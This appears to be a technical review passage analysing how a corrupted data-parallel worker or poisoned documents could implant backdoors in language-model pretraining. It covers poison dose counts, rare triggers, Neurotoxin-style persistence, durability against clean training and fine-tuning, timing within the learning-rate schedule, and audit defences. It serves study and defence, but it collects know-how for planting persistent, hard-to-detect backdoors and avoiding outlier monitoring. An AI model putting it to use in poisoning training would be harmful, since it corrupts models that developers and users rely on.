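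This estimate is optimistic for the attacker, and it comes from a network with 10 million parameters. It also assumes that honest gradients don't counteract the attack and that the attacker can keep finding a useful direction. The pipeline experiment partly supports the last assumption, because a change the attacker calculated beforehand still worked when added during fine-tuning. But fine-tuning starts from a nearly finished model. The model changes much more in early pretraining, so a direction calculated in advance would probably soon become useless.

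A backdoor is also harder to implant when workers draw on the same shuffled data. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) describes an attack in which a few clients all push toward the same backdoored model. The attack worked best when honest clients had very different data, because the honest updates varied widely while the malicious ones were aligned.

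Rare triggers carry over better because their advantage depends on the data, not on who sends the update. A type of airplane that is unusual in CIFAR-10 may be common in text from the whole web, so the attacker would need a rarer trigger. This is easy with text, since the attacker can invent a word or an unlikely combination of words.

Pretraining may itself become more like federated learning. *Photon* (Sani, Iacob and colleagues) presents a system for pretraining language models across weakly connected groups of GPUs, using federated methods to reduce the data they exchange. Each participant in such a run could be an entire cluster. If ten clusters had equal weight, a corrupted one would supply 10 percent of each update, a hundred times the share of one worker among 1,000.

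## The 250-document experiment and one worker's share of the data

An attacker who can only replace a worker's training text may need to replace very little of it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used 250 poisoned documents to implant a simple backdoor in language models of up to 13 billion parameters. They considered an attacker who posts documents on public websites, but their result also applies to a corrupted worker. Over the same training run, one worker among a thousand would process about 600 times as much text as those documents contain.

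### Why it does not matter which worker processes a document

Suppose a batch contains B sequences of equal length, and gᵢ is the gradient for sequence i. The averaged gradient is

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) / B

This formula does not depend on how the sequences are divided among the workers. Each worker averages over its own sequences, and the run then averages the workers' results. When every worker has the same number of sequences, this gives the same result as averaging over all B sequences at once.

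For example, suppose two workers train a one-parameter model on two sequences each. The clean sequences give gradients of 1 and 3, and the poisoned ones give 9 and 11. If one worker has both poisoned sequences, the workers send averages of 2 and 10. If each worker has one, with 1 paired with 9 and 3 with 11, they send 5 and 7. The average across workers is 6 in both cases.

Ten poisoned documents on one worker change the model exactly as much as the same ten documents spread over ten workers in the same step. Data-poisoning experiments scatter their documents at random, but their results also apply if a single worker processes all of them, provided the poisoned documents in each batch fit into that worker's share.

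This identity holds only if every token has the same weight. Some training software averages the loss over each worker's tokens before averaging across workers, so tokens on a worker with less text get more weight. The difference is small in pretraining, where developers normally fill every sequence with text.

Clipping each worker's gradient before averaging, or replacing the mean with Krum or the median, also breaks the identity. Ten poisoned documents on one worker could make its gradient an outlier, whereas one document on each of ten workers would hardly be noticeable. Under a plain average, the grouping affects what someone monitoring the workers could see, but not what the model learns.

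### Models trained from scratch

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio commonly estimated to make the best use of a fixed amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount in separate runs, so the datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each dataset and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

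The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger string, a behavior that is easy to test right after pretraining. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers can be tested only after the model has learned to refuse harmful requests.

To test the backdoor, the researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and is roughly the number of equally likely options for each token. They counted the backdoor as working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

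The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but did not work reliably at any size with 100. Anthropic, which took part in the study, published charts showing that 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 or more in the others. With 500 documents, the final increase was about 355 to 460 at all four sizes.

The table shows how rare the 250 documents were in the main runs.

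| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Average distance between poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million tokens |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 160 million tokens |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million tokens |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1 billion tokens |

The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but did not need more poisoned documents. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which may have offset the additional clean text. The runs with half and twice the usual data partly separate the effects of model size and clean text. They varied the amount of clean text fourfold without changing the model's size, and the backdoor still appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents. The experiment cannot separate the two effects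 for larger differences in the amount of text.

The minimum may also be well below 250 for the larger models. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter runs, perplexity began to climb after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so the runs with only 100 may have ended just short of the threshold.

### The dose as a share of one worker's text

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The table compares this with the text that one worker would process in the 260-billion-token run.

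| Workers (N) | Tokens processed by one worker | Share of them needed for 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2 billion | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 260 million | 0.16% |
| 10,000 | 26 million | 1.6% |

The documents would no longer fit into one worker's share only if the run had more than about 619,000 workers.

This margin does not require the number of documents to stay constant in larger runs. Suppose instead that it grows in proportion to the training data. One worker's share grows in the same proportion, so a worker among 1,000 would still need to replace only 0.16 percent of its text. It would run out of room only if a backdoor required poisoning more than 0.1 percent of all the data, about 600 times the rate in the 13-billion-parameter runs. (Other researchers have tested backdoors at exactly that 0.1 percent rate after a full post-training pipeline.)

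In the main phase of Llama 3 405B's training, each of the 128 workers processed 131,072 tokens per step. At that rate, one worker would also get through the documents' 420,000 tokens quickly, in just over three steps.

A corrupted worker also avoids what Anthropic considers the main obstacle for attackers, getting documents they control into the training data. Developers filter web text before training starts, so their filters would not examine text a worker substitutes later. Random recomputation from the official dataset, as in the scheme of Gorbunov and colleagues, could still reveal the substitution.

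### How much averaging diluted each document

Souly and colleagues do not give the batch size for the models they trained from scratch. In their other pretraining experiments, they used Pythia, a family of open models, with batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, or about 2.1 million tokens per batch.

If the 13-billion-parameter runs used the same batch size, an average poisoned document of 1,680 tokens made up about 1/1,250 of its batch. Averaging would have diluted the document slightly more than it dilutes one worker among 1,000. The run would have taken about 124,000 steps, and only one in 500 would have included a poisoned document.

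Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used smaller batches in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretraining models of up to 4 billion parameters with about 786,000 tokens per batch. A document of 1,680 tokens would be about 1/470 of such a batch. At either batch size, the 250-document experiment suggests that a few hundred ordinary gradients can implant a backdoor even when averaging divides each of them by several hundred or more.

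### Why clean text does not dilute the backdoor away

In plain gradient descent with learning rate γ, a poisoned document with gradient p moves the parameters by γp/B during its step. If n such documents all push in the same direction, together they move the parameters by

n · γ · p / B

The total number of training steps does not appear in this formula. With a fixed batch size, more clean text adds steps without poison but does not weaken the poisoned steps. A larger batch weakens the effect of each poisoned document, but it weakens the effect of each clean document equally, and developers often raise the learning rate to compensate.

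Later steps on clean data could still reverse the change, but their gradients should barely weaken a backdoor with a rare trigger. The experiment supports this. In the 13-billion-parameter runs, about a billion tokens separated one poisoned document from the next, over 20 times as many as in the 600-million-parameter runs. If clean text had quickly erased the effect of each poisoned document, the larger models would probably have needed many more of them.

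Damage to a model's general quality behaves differently. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained language models with different shares of corrupted text and measured how much their perplexity on clean text increased. They did not test backdoors. The relative increase approximately followed

C · ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a are fitted constants. They proved that a would generally be 2 if the loss were smooth and had a well-defined minimum, so that a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. In their training runs, a was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. But the damage still depended on the share of poisoned text, which is what one would expect when every clean batch counteracts it.

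Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model with 8 billion parameters to answer in German, then had it generate lists of numbers from prompts that all included the name "Michael". The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists did not learn to answer in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists from prompts without that name, the model answered in German on 72 percent of test prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

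The likely reason is that the poisoned examples alone do not show whether the German goes with the name or with the number task. The clean examples settle this, because they contain the same task without the name. Clarke and colleagues describe the effect with a simple regression model, in which the model shows a fraction L of the behavior when the trigger is present:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

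Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c the number of clean ones, and q measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the tendency to stay close to the original model. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, L rises from 3 percent without clean data to 76 percent with 100,000 closely matching clean examples.

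Adding clean data shrinks only the last term. The term c/n_p remains, so an attack with too few poisoned examples will fail however much clean data there is. In the experiment with 100,000 clean lists, the attack needed about 500 poisoned lists.

This mechanism may not explain the pretraining result. Clarke and colleagues tested small models and mostly trained only small add-on sets of parameters. They also found that when poisoning rates were so low that batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example, more clean data again weakened the backdoor. The 250 documents probably averaged far fewer than one per batch. A data-parallel worker contributes to every batch, so a persistent attacker could avoid this limit.

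The optimizer also mattered. When the researchers replaced AdamW with plain gradient descent in the number experiment, the model never answered in German. This fits the earlier analysis that Adam can amplify weak gradients where honest ones are close to zero, but the researchers did not test that explanation directly.

### Language switching and the number of poisoned steps

Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. To save computation, they resumed pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from a checkpoint (a saved copy) taken halfway through its original run. The attack success rate was the share of triggered prompts after which the model switched languages.

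Training ran for 300 steps with 0.1 to 5 percent of the data poisoned. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned sequences the model had trained on, and the amount of clean text between them made little difference. In a related test, a poisoned model scored within one percentage point of the original on seven standard benchmarks, so an operator who checked only general ability would have missed the backdoor.

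The researchers made 10, 25 or 50 percent of the sequences in each poisoned batch malicious, and the model needed more poisoned sequences when they were packed more densely. They hypothesize that a model must take a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data. A hundred poisoned sequences in one batch produce a single update, but spreading them over a hundred batches produces a hundred updates, each calculated after the model has learned something from the previous ones.

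A test with batches of only poisoned sequences is consistent with this. The researchers started from checkpoints at 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 steps of a 143,000-step run, all with the same low learning rate. The backdoor reached a high success rate in each model after four poisoned batches, no matter how much clean text the model had seen. The four batches contained 4,096 poisoned sequences, about 16 times as many as the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment, but produced only four updates. The two backdoors are too different for an exact comparison.

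If the hypothesis is correct, a single worker's small share of the data is less of a handicap than it appears. With 128 equal workers, one that processed only poisoned text would poison just 0.78 percent of each batch, far below the lowest density in these tests, so its poison would be spread over many steps. Souly and colleagues expect that density would not matter in realistic attacks, because poisoned documents would be too rare for many to fall in the same batch.

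### Fine-tuning and more complex behaviors

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 again had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. In a separate language-switching test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack succeeded more than 80 percent of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at every dataset size.

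The researchers fitted a formula to the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo:

attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

where n is the number of training examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. By this formula, increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the required β by only about five. They warn that the form of the equation depends heavily on which mathematical operations the fitting software may use, so it is better treated as a summary of these tests than as a law.

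The learning rate had a much larger effect. With 1,000 training examples, cutting the rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 percent success from 20 to 90. A worker compromised late in a run, when the learning rate is usually low, might therefore need more poisoned text than one compromised earlier.

Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found a similar threshold with a different kind of poison. Each poisoned example paired a harmful request and a trigger with the one-word answer "Sure", so none contained a harmful answer. In models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, the attack became effective at around 50 poisoned examples, largely regardless of whether the dataset had 1,000 or 10,000 examples. Up to about 80 percent of harmful requests with the trigger led to unsafe answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, however, usually answered "Sure" and then stopped.

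More complex behaviors may need far more poisoned data. Hu and colleagues tried to implant a backdoor that would make a computer-use model run an attacker's command when it encountered a rare string. They pretrained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens and tested it after post-training. They counted an attack on a test prompt as successful if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

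| Poisoned share of pretraining data | Prompts on which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| 0.0005% (2,500 documents) | 1.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 20.0% |

The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment, yet the backdoor barely worked. This is the strongest evidence so far against assuming that 250 documents are enough for any behavior. The model may never have learned the backdoor properly, or post-training may have removed most of it, and the experiment does not show which. The results at the two lower rates come from single runs, and Hu and colleagues attribute the dip at 0.01 percent to random variation.

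One worker among 1,000 would have to replace all of its text for the entire run to reach a rate of 0.1 percent. This attack would have none of the roughly 600-fold margin available for gibberish, and it would still fail on most prompts.

Anthropic likewise cautions that the number of poisoned documents needed may not stay constant for larger models or for behaviors such as writing insecure code, which earlier work found harder to implant than gibberish. Gibberish is especially easy because almost any incoherent output will do. Language switching is harder because the model has to continue the text sensibly in German, but it can already produce some German and needs to learn only when to use it.

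### Can poisoned data do everything a false gradient can?

Whatever works with poisoned data alone also works for a worker that can send any vector. The reverse is less certain.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that data can be just as powerful under certain conditions. They studied personalized federated learning, in which every user has a separate model and a shared model links them. The proof assumes that:

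- Each user's loss is convex, meaning that it is shaped like a bowl, without separate valleys.
- The learning rate is constant.
- Users who supply enough honest data eventually get the model they want.

Suppose an attacker can steer the shared model to some target by sending false gradients that settle on a fixed value. The theorem shows that a fabricated dataset can bring the shared model as close to that target as the attacker wants. In outline, the steady false gradient has the same effect as fixing the attacker's own model at a certain point. Honest training on enough data labeled to match that point will bring the attacker's model there.

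The amount of data can be large, though. In linear regression with N users, a single fabricated data point is enough, but its input has to grow in proportion to N and its label in proportion to N². With many users, such a point would be easy to spot. The attacker could use points of ordinary size instead, but the number needed is proportional to N². These requirements grow because the attacker has to overcome the combined influence of the other users. A backdoor with a rare trigger largely avoids this problem.

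In an experiment with handwritten digits, Farhadkhani and colleagues used 2,000 fabricated images to attack a simple linear classifier trained on 60,000 genuine ones. The attack pushed the classifier toward labeling every digit as the next one up, with 9 becoming 0.

The theorem does not cover deep neural networks. Two neurons in the same layer can swap places without changing what the network computes, so data cannot determine a unique set of parameters. The theorem can still apply if training changes only the last layer.

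Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier studied this question on neural networks in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024). At each step, they calculated a harmful gradient and then searched for images whose correctly computed gradients came close to it. Their attacker knew the current parameters and had a separate set of clean images, but did not see the other data in the batch. An attacker inside a data-parallel worker would be in a similar position, because every worker has a copy of the model.

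The attacks aimed to ruin a CIFAR-10 image classifier, not to implant a backdoor. When 1 percent of the gradients were false, accuracy fell to about 10 percent, no better than guessing, under both plain gradient descent and Adam. With 1 percent poisoned images and plain gradient descent, the strongest attack, adapted from one by Baruch and colleagues, made training break down in three of four runs.

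With Adam, the same attack barely worked. The classifier's best validation accuracy fell only from 67.1 to 66.3 percent, and it reached its best accuracy after six passes through the data instead of four. With 20 percent of the images poisoned, accuracy was still 62.1 percent.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, far fewer than the parameters of a typical network, so most possible gradients do not correspond to any image. Matching a chosen gradient with text would probably be even harder, because an attacker cannot adjust tokens by small amounts. An attacker who can only replace text is therefore unlikely to control a large language model as freely as one who can send any vector.

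An attacker doesn't need that much freedom to implant a backdoor. They can write examples of the desired behavior, and the ordinary gradients from those examples will point toward it. The experiments of Souly and colleagues therefore indicate a lower bound on what a corrupted worker could achieve.

### How well the backdoors lasted

The 250-document experiment did not test whether the backdoor would survive long training on clean data. The poisoned documents were scattered throughout each dataset, so in the 13-billion-parameter runs the last one came, on average, about a billion tokens before the end of training.

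Souly and colleagues tested durability in the Pythia models. After the German backdoor reached a success rate of nearly 100 percent, they continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been mixed into the data. One backdoor initially faded faster than another but worked better after 3,000 steps. Because they had compared only three mixtures, the researchers did not draw a general rule.

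In another test, they trained on five fully poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's original schedule, then on clean text for the remaining 1,000 or so steps. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop of the same size took several times as long as the one before. Immediately after poisoning, strings similar to the trigger sometimes activated the backdoor too, but clean training soon made this rare. This would help an attacker by making the backdoor harder to discover by accident.

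Fine-tuning removed backdoors more thoroughly. The table shows what happened to the attack success rate in three tests.

| Model and backdoor | Later fine-tuning | Attack success rate afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, complies with harmful requests | 100,000 harmless examples | Near zero |
| Pythia 6.9B, switches to German | 2,000 German questions answered in English | Near zero |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, switches to German | At least 100 German questions answered in English | Below 30% |

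The Llama result is striking because the later examples were not aimed at the backdoor. But the researchers implanted that backdoor at the start of fine-tuning, so it may have been easier to remove than one learned over a long pretraining run.

The Pythia backdoor did come from pretraining, and 250 fine-tuning steps removed nearly all of it. Training the model to follow instructions first made no difference. But the researchers knew what the backdoor did and trained directly against it. A developer who didn't know that the model might switch to German would have little reason to train against that. Ordinary safety training is closer to this test when a backdoor unlocks harmful answers, because developers already train models to refuse harmful requests.

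Souly and colleagues did not post-train the models they trained from scratch, so their 250-document result applies only to models that have only been pretrained.

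## Whether later honest steps remove a backdoor

Honest training weakens most backdoors, but at very different speeds. In federated learning, some backdoors have faded within a few dozen rounds after the attacker left, while others have lasted more than 900 rounds. The speed depends largely on whether honest gradients change the parameters that the backdoor uses. A malicious worker that stays in the run can also restore what each honest step removes.

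### Which parameters honest gradients overwrite

*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) explains why backdoors fade using the example of a single parameter that the attacker has raised to create a backdoor. If the model also uses that parameter for ordinary inputs, honest gradients may push it back down in any later round, so the backdoor becomes less likely to survive as training continues. Otherwise, honest gradients mostly leave the parameter unchanged.

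Most of an averaged gradient's length usually comes from a small fraction of the parameters. In Neurotoxin, the attacker finds these parameters in the previous round's average and leaves them unchanged while training the backdoor into the rest. Excluding about 1 percent of the parameters worked well, but excluding many more made the backdoor too hard to learn.

The researchers mainly tested a model that predicts the next word in Reddit posts. The backdoor made it insult groups of people when completing phrases about them. They defined a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds from the attacker's departure until the attack success rate fell below 50 percent. The attacker controlled one device in each round it joined, and the server clipped all updates.

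| Test | Lifespan of ordinary attack | Lifespan with Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|
| Main example, 10 devices per round | 11 rounds | 67 rounds |
| Three-word trigger | 78 | 123 |
| Two-word trigger | 54 | 93 |
| Trigger of one common word | 32 | 122 |
| 100 devices per round | 56 | 154 |

In the last test, the attacker accounted for 1 percent of each average, close to one worker's 0.78 percent in the main phase of Llama 3 405B's training. The attacker took part in 150 rounds, and the backdoor lasted slightly more than 150 rounds after it stopped. However, each update combined many training steps, as in the other federated experiments.

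A data-parallel worker normally has the information this attack needs because it receives the averaged gradient at every step, though in a sharded run a chip may keep only its own slice of that gradient. An attacker who can only replace text cannot choose which parameters to change and has to rely on a rare trigger.

Adam may reduce the benefit of choosing quiet parameters, because its rescaling can turn small but noisy honest gradients into steps as large as those from big gradients. The devices in Neurotoxin's tests used plain gradient descent, which does not do this. When the server in those tests added a little random noise to every parameter, the lifespan of Neurotoxin's backdoor fell from 70 rounds to 41, while the ordinary attack's fell only from 17 to 13. Neurotoxin's backdoor had lasted partly because little noise reached the quiet parameters.

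Curvature matters too. *BadCLIP++* (2026), which studies models that match images with text, derives a limit on how much a clean training step can weaken a backdoor. For a plain gradient step with learning rate γ, limits of this kind have the form

increase in backdoor loss ≤ −γ · (inner product of g_b and g_c) + (κ/2) · γ² · (length of g_c)²

where g_b is the gradient of the backdoor loss, g_c is the clean gradient and κ measures how sharply the backdoor loss curves. The first term is the inner-product condition again: a clean step that points the right way can even help the backdoor. The second term allows for damage when the two gradients are at right angles. It is small if the loss is nearly flat or the learning rate is low. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that Neurotoxin's backdoors had lower curvature than ordinary ones, as well as longer lifespans.

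### Newer measurements of durability

Later attacks were designed to fit triggered inputs into the model's existing representations, so that honest training would conflict with them less. On image datasets, *Chameleon* (2023) made backdoors last 1.2 to 4 times as long as earlier methods did. In a test without defenses in *SPA* (2025), three malicious clients attacked during a 100-round window, and the success rate stayed above 90 percent for more than 900 rounds afterward.

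*Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) removed the malicious clients after 400 rounds. Its own backdoor remained highly effective, while Neurotoxin's gradually declined. *DOPA* (2025) reports attack success close to 100 percent through 2,000 rounds with a single malicious client under several defenses, but this shows durability only if the client had stopped sending updates.

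A backdoor can keep working at a lower success rate long after its measured lifespan ends. In *STAIN-FL* (2026), backdoors faded quickly while their success rate was above 40 percent, then persisted at lower levels for hundreds of rounds. One never settled below 20 percent in the 919 rounds after the attack. By Neurotoxin's definition, that backdoor would have counted as dead, but an attacker who can try a trigger repeatedly may not need a higher rate. Souly and colleagues measured a similar slow decay in language-model pretraining.

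These rounds are hard to convert into pretraining steps. If each client took 25 steps per round, as in the digit experiment of Sun and colleagues, 900 rounds would be 22,500 steps per client, less than 2 percent of the 1,200,000 steps in Meta's learning-rate schedule.

### Injection and fading as a Markov chain

Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, calculate how often a backdoor would be active while attackers and honest trainers work against each other. In their setting, the model's owner hires a group of outside trainers and gives each training step to one of them at random. They describe the process as a Markov chain, a model that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. It uses these quantities:

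- p is the probability that a malicious trainer performs a given step, and q = 1 − p is the probability that an honest one does.
- τ (tau) is the number of malicious steps needed to bring the attack success rate up to a chosen threshold.
- π (pi, here not the circle constant) is the number of honest steps in a row that the backdoor can survive above the threshold. One more honest step pushes it below.

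In the best case for the attacker, honest steps do not undo an unfinished backdoor. Each malicious step then takes 1/p steps to come around on average, and the expected injection time is

τ / p

In the worst case, a single honest step erases all progress, so the attacker needs τ malicious steps in a row. The expected time becomes

(1 − p^τ) / (q · p^τ)

Once the backdoor works, any malicious step restores it to full strength. Removing it therefore takes π + 1 honest steps in a row, and the expected fading time is

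(1 − q^(π+1)) / (p · q^(π+1))

If one trainer in 1,000 is malicious (p = 0.001), with τ = 5 and π = 10, injecting the backdoor takes 5,000 steps in the best case and about 10^15 in the worst. The worst case is hundreds of millions of times longer than Meta's planned run. Once injected, the backdoor fades after about 11 steps.

In the best case for the attacker, the backdoor would work about 1.1 percent of the time over a long run. After it fades, one more malicious step restores it for another 11 steps, but the wait for that step averages 1,000 steps. In the worst case, the attacker has to start over and the backdoor almost never works.

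The answer therefore depends heavily on whether partial progress toward a backdoor survives later honest steps. Two findings suggest that much of it does. The 250-document experiment succeeded in models that processed about a billion tokens between one poisoned document and the next. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that backdoors can return after apparently successful removal. Brief fine-tuning on a few poisoned samples raised the attack's success rate above 80 percent in most cases but had little effect on models that had never had a backdoor, so a low success rate does not prove that a model has returned to a clean state.

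Seddik and colleagues also tested their approach on ResNet-18, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 with 100 simulated trainers, half of them malicious. Malicious trainers added a small pixel pattern to 30 percent of the images in their batches to make the classifier assign the wrong class. The table shows averages over ten simulations after 10,000 steps.

| Setting | Attack success rate | Accuracy on ordinary images |
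|---|---|---|
| Single trainer, no defense | 99.80% | 79.65% |
| Half the trainers malicious, fading alone | 99.52% | 80.09% |
| Half malicious, fading plus audits of 10% of steps | 7.20% | 80.06% |

Fading alone was very unlikely to remove the backdoor in this experiment. The researchers estimated τ = 2 and π = 27 for this attack, so removal would take 28 honest steps in a row. With half the trainers malicious, the chance that any given 28 steps are all honest is about one in 268 million. If only one trainer in 1,000 were malicious, with the same τ and π, the backdoor would work at most 2.8 percent of the time. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether fading would defeat a lone attacker.

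The audits worked mainly because the owner gave any trainer who failed one a smaller chance of being chosen again. Each audit had a 90 percent chance of detecting a malicious step, so auditing a tenth of the steps would by itself block only 9 percent of the malicious ones and lower p from 0.5 to 0.455. The audits added 2.76 percent to the training time, assuming that checking a step takes 30 percent as long as performing it. In a company's own cluster, the operator could remove a worker after its first confirmed false gradient.

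### A small share of every step

Each trainer in this model takes whole steps alone, while a data-parallel worker among 1,000 contributes a thousandth of every step. On average, that equals one full step in 1,000. But the worker can renew the backdoor continuously, whereas the lone trainer must wait about 1,000 honest steps between its own.

A simple calculation shows when this helps. Let s be the strength of the backdoor, with s = 1 at the threshold. A fully malicious step adds 1/τ, so one worker among N adds 1/(τN) per step. If honest training removes a fraction δ of the current strength at each step, the backdoor levels off at

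s = 1 / (τ · N · δ)

The backdoor reaches the threshold only if 1/δ is greater than τN, where 1/δ is roughly the number of steps the backdoor would take to shrink to 37 percent of its strength if the worker stopped. With τ = 5, 1/δ must exceed 640 steps for 128 workers and 5,000 steps for 1,000 workers.

If the backdoor fades in about ten steps, one worker among 1,000 never builds it to more than 0.2 percent of the strength it needs to work. The occasional full step would serve the attacker better, since it at least produces a working backdoor now and then. If the fading time 1/δ is 10,000 steps, the backdoor reaches the threshold after about 7,000 steps and then works for as long as the worker stays.

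The Pythia tests by Souly and colleagues suggest that the slower case is realistic for language models. The model learned the backdoor from four fully poisoned batches, and the backdoor still worked some of the time after about 1,000 clean steps. With τ = 4, the required fading time is 512 steps for 128 workers and 4,000 for 1,000. A persistent worker among 128 could plausibly maintain such a backdoor, but it is less clear that one among 1,000 could.

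This estimate assumes that a thousandth of a malicious step has a thousandth of the effect. The attacker may do better than that, because Souly and colleagues needed fewer poisoned sequences when they spread the sequences over more steps.

### Early, late and interrupted attacks

Seddik and colleagues assume that attackers do not know when training will end. An attacker who knew could poison only the last few steps, leaving no time for the backdoor to fade. A data-parallel worker usually does know, at least roughly, because its software follows the same learning-rate schedule as every other worker's. But learning rates are usually low at the end of a run, so the last steps change the model very little.

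AdamW also uses weight decay, which multiplies every parameter by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight-decay setting. This shrinks an update slightly at every later step, even if no honest gradient opposes it. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) uses this to estimate how much each step contributes to the finished model. The contribution is proportional to the learning rate at that step times the fraction that survives all later weight decay.

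The table applies their formula to an invented run of a million steps, in which the learning rate falls steadily from 0.0001 to zero and λ is 0.1.

| Training completed | Learning rate, relative to its peak | Fraction surviving weight decay | Contribution, relative to the best moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.7% | 4% |
| 25% | 75% | 6% | 23% |
| 50% | 50% | 29% | 75% |
| 68% | 32% | 60% | 100% |
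| 90% | 10% | 95% | 50% |
| 99% | 1% | nearly 100% | 5% |

Early updates lose even more than this, because the rest of the model changes around them. Bergsma and colleagues measured the effect by testing finished models on their own training text, in the order the models had processed it. The models, which had 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters, did about as well on the earliest text as on text they had never processed. In one run, the learning rate dropped to 1 percent of its peak after 70 percent of the steps, and the model best retained text from just before the drop. When the researchers retrained the model with a block of computer code at different points, it also learned most from code placed just before the drop.

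The very last steps of a training run can have little effect. Training Llama 3 on grade-school math problems at the end of the run greatly improved the 8-billion-parameter model's results on such problems but did not help the 405-billion-parameter model. Bergsma and colleagues point out that this final phase lasted only about three steps for the larger model, while its learning rate fell from an already tiny value to zero. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) similarly reports that adding more high-quality text to the last tenth of a run slightly lowered the model's scores when the learning rate followed a gradual cosine curve. The model's developers suspect that the learning rate was by then too low for the model to adapt.

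A low learning rate does not always hinder an attack. Souly and colleagues repeated their timing test using Pythia's original learning rate at each checkpoint. The backdoor again needed roughly the same number of fully poisoned batches at all three checkpoints, although the results at the earliest were noisier. The last checkpoint was 1,000 steps before the end of the run. An attack late in a run can therefore work as long as the learning rate is still well above zero.

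If the operator removes the worker midway, whether the backdoor survives depends on how it decays. If the backdoor with 1/δ = 10,000 steps loses the same fraction of its strength at every step, nothing measurable remains after 600,000 clean steps, half of Meta's planned run. If it instead weakens with the logarithm of the number of steps, as in one of the Pythia tests, some of it might remain. Souly and colleagues followed their backdoors for at most about 3,000 clean steps, far too few to settle the question. The operator can avoid the problem by restarting from a checkpoint saved before the compromise, provided someone can work out when it began.

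*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) finds that fine-tuning erases more of what a model learned in pretraining if the learning rate had decayed to a low value by the end of pretraining. This could help remove a backdoor, although Hu and colleagues found that a backdoor implanted by poisoning 0.1 percent of the pretraining data survived SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning can also remove only part of a backdoor. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), a model sometimes still responded to the trigger, but with a different action.

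### Lasting changes from faulty hardware

Small errors from faulty machines can permanently change a model's parameters without giving it any particular behavior. Ma and colleagues found that the parameters drifted at similar speeds on most of the faulty machines they studied, even though some made errors far more often than others. One machine made no errors for 450 steps, and then its model quickly drifted away from the healthy copy too. The researchers concluded that the errors mainly started the drift and that the shape of the loss determined its speed.

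Most of these changes had little effect on what the models could do. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on question-answering tasks, most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the one from the healthy machine. Their answers differed from the healthy model's no more than they would have if the training data had been shuffled differently. On one task, however, a fault near the end of training caused a sudden rise in the loss and left the model with zero accuracy. Later steps repaired the damage from similar spikes earlier in training.

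All of these models trained entirely on one machine, so averaging did not dilute the errors. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) also used a single GPU in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, where they deliberately flipped bits during training. In a broad survey of faults, the parameters always ended up different from those of a fault-free run, even when the loss stayed about the same.

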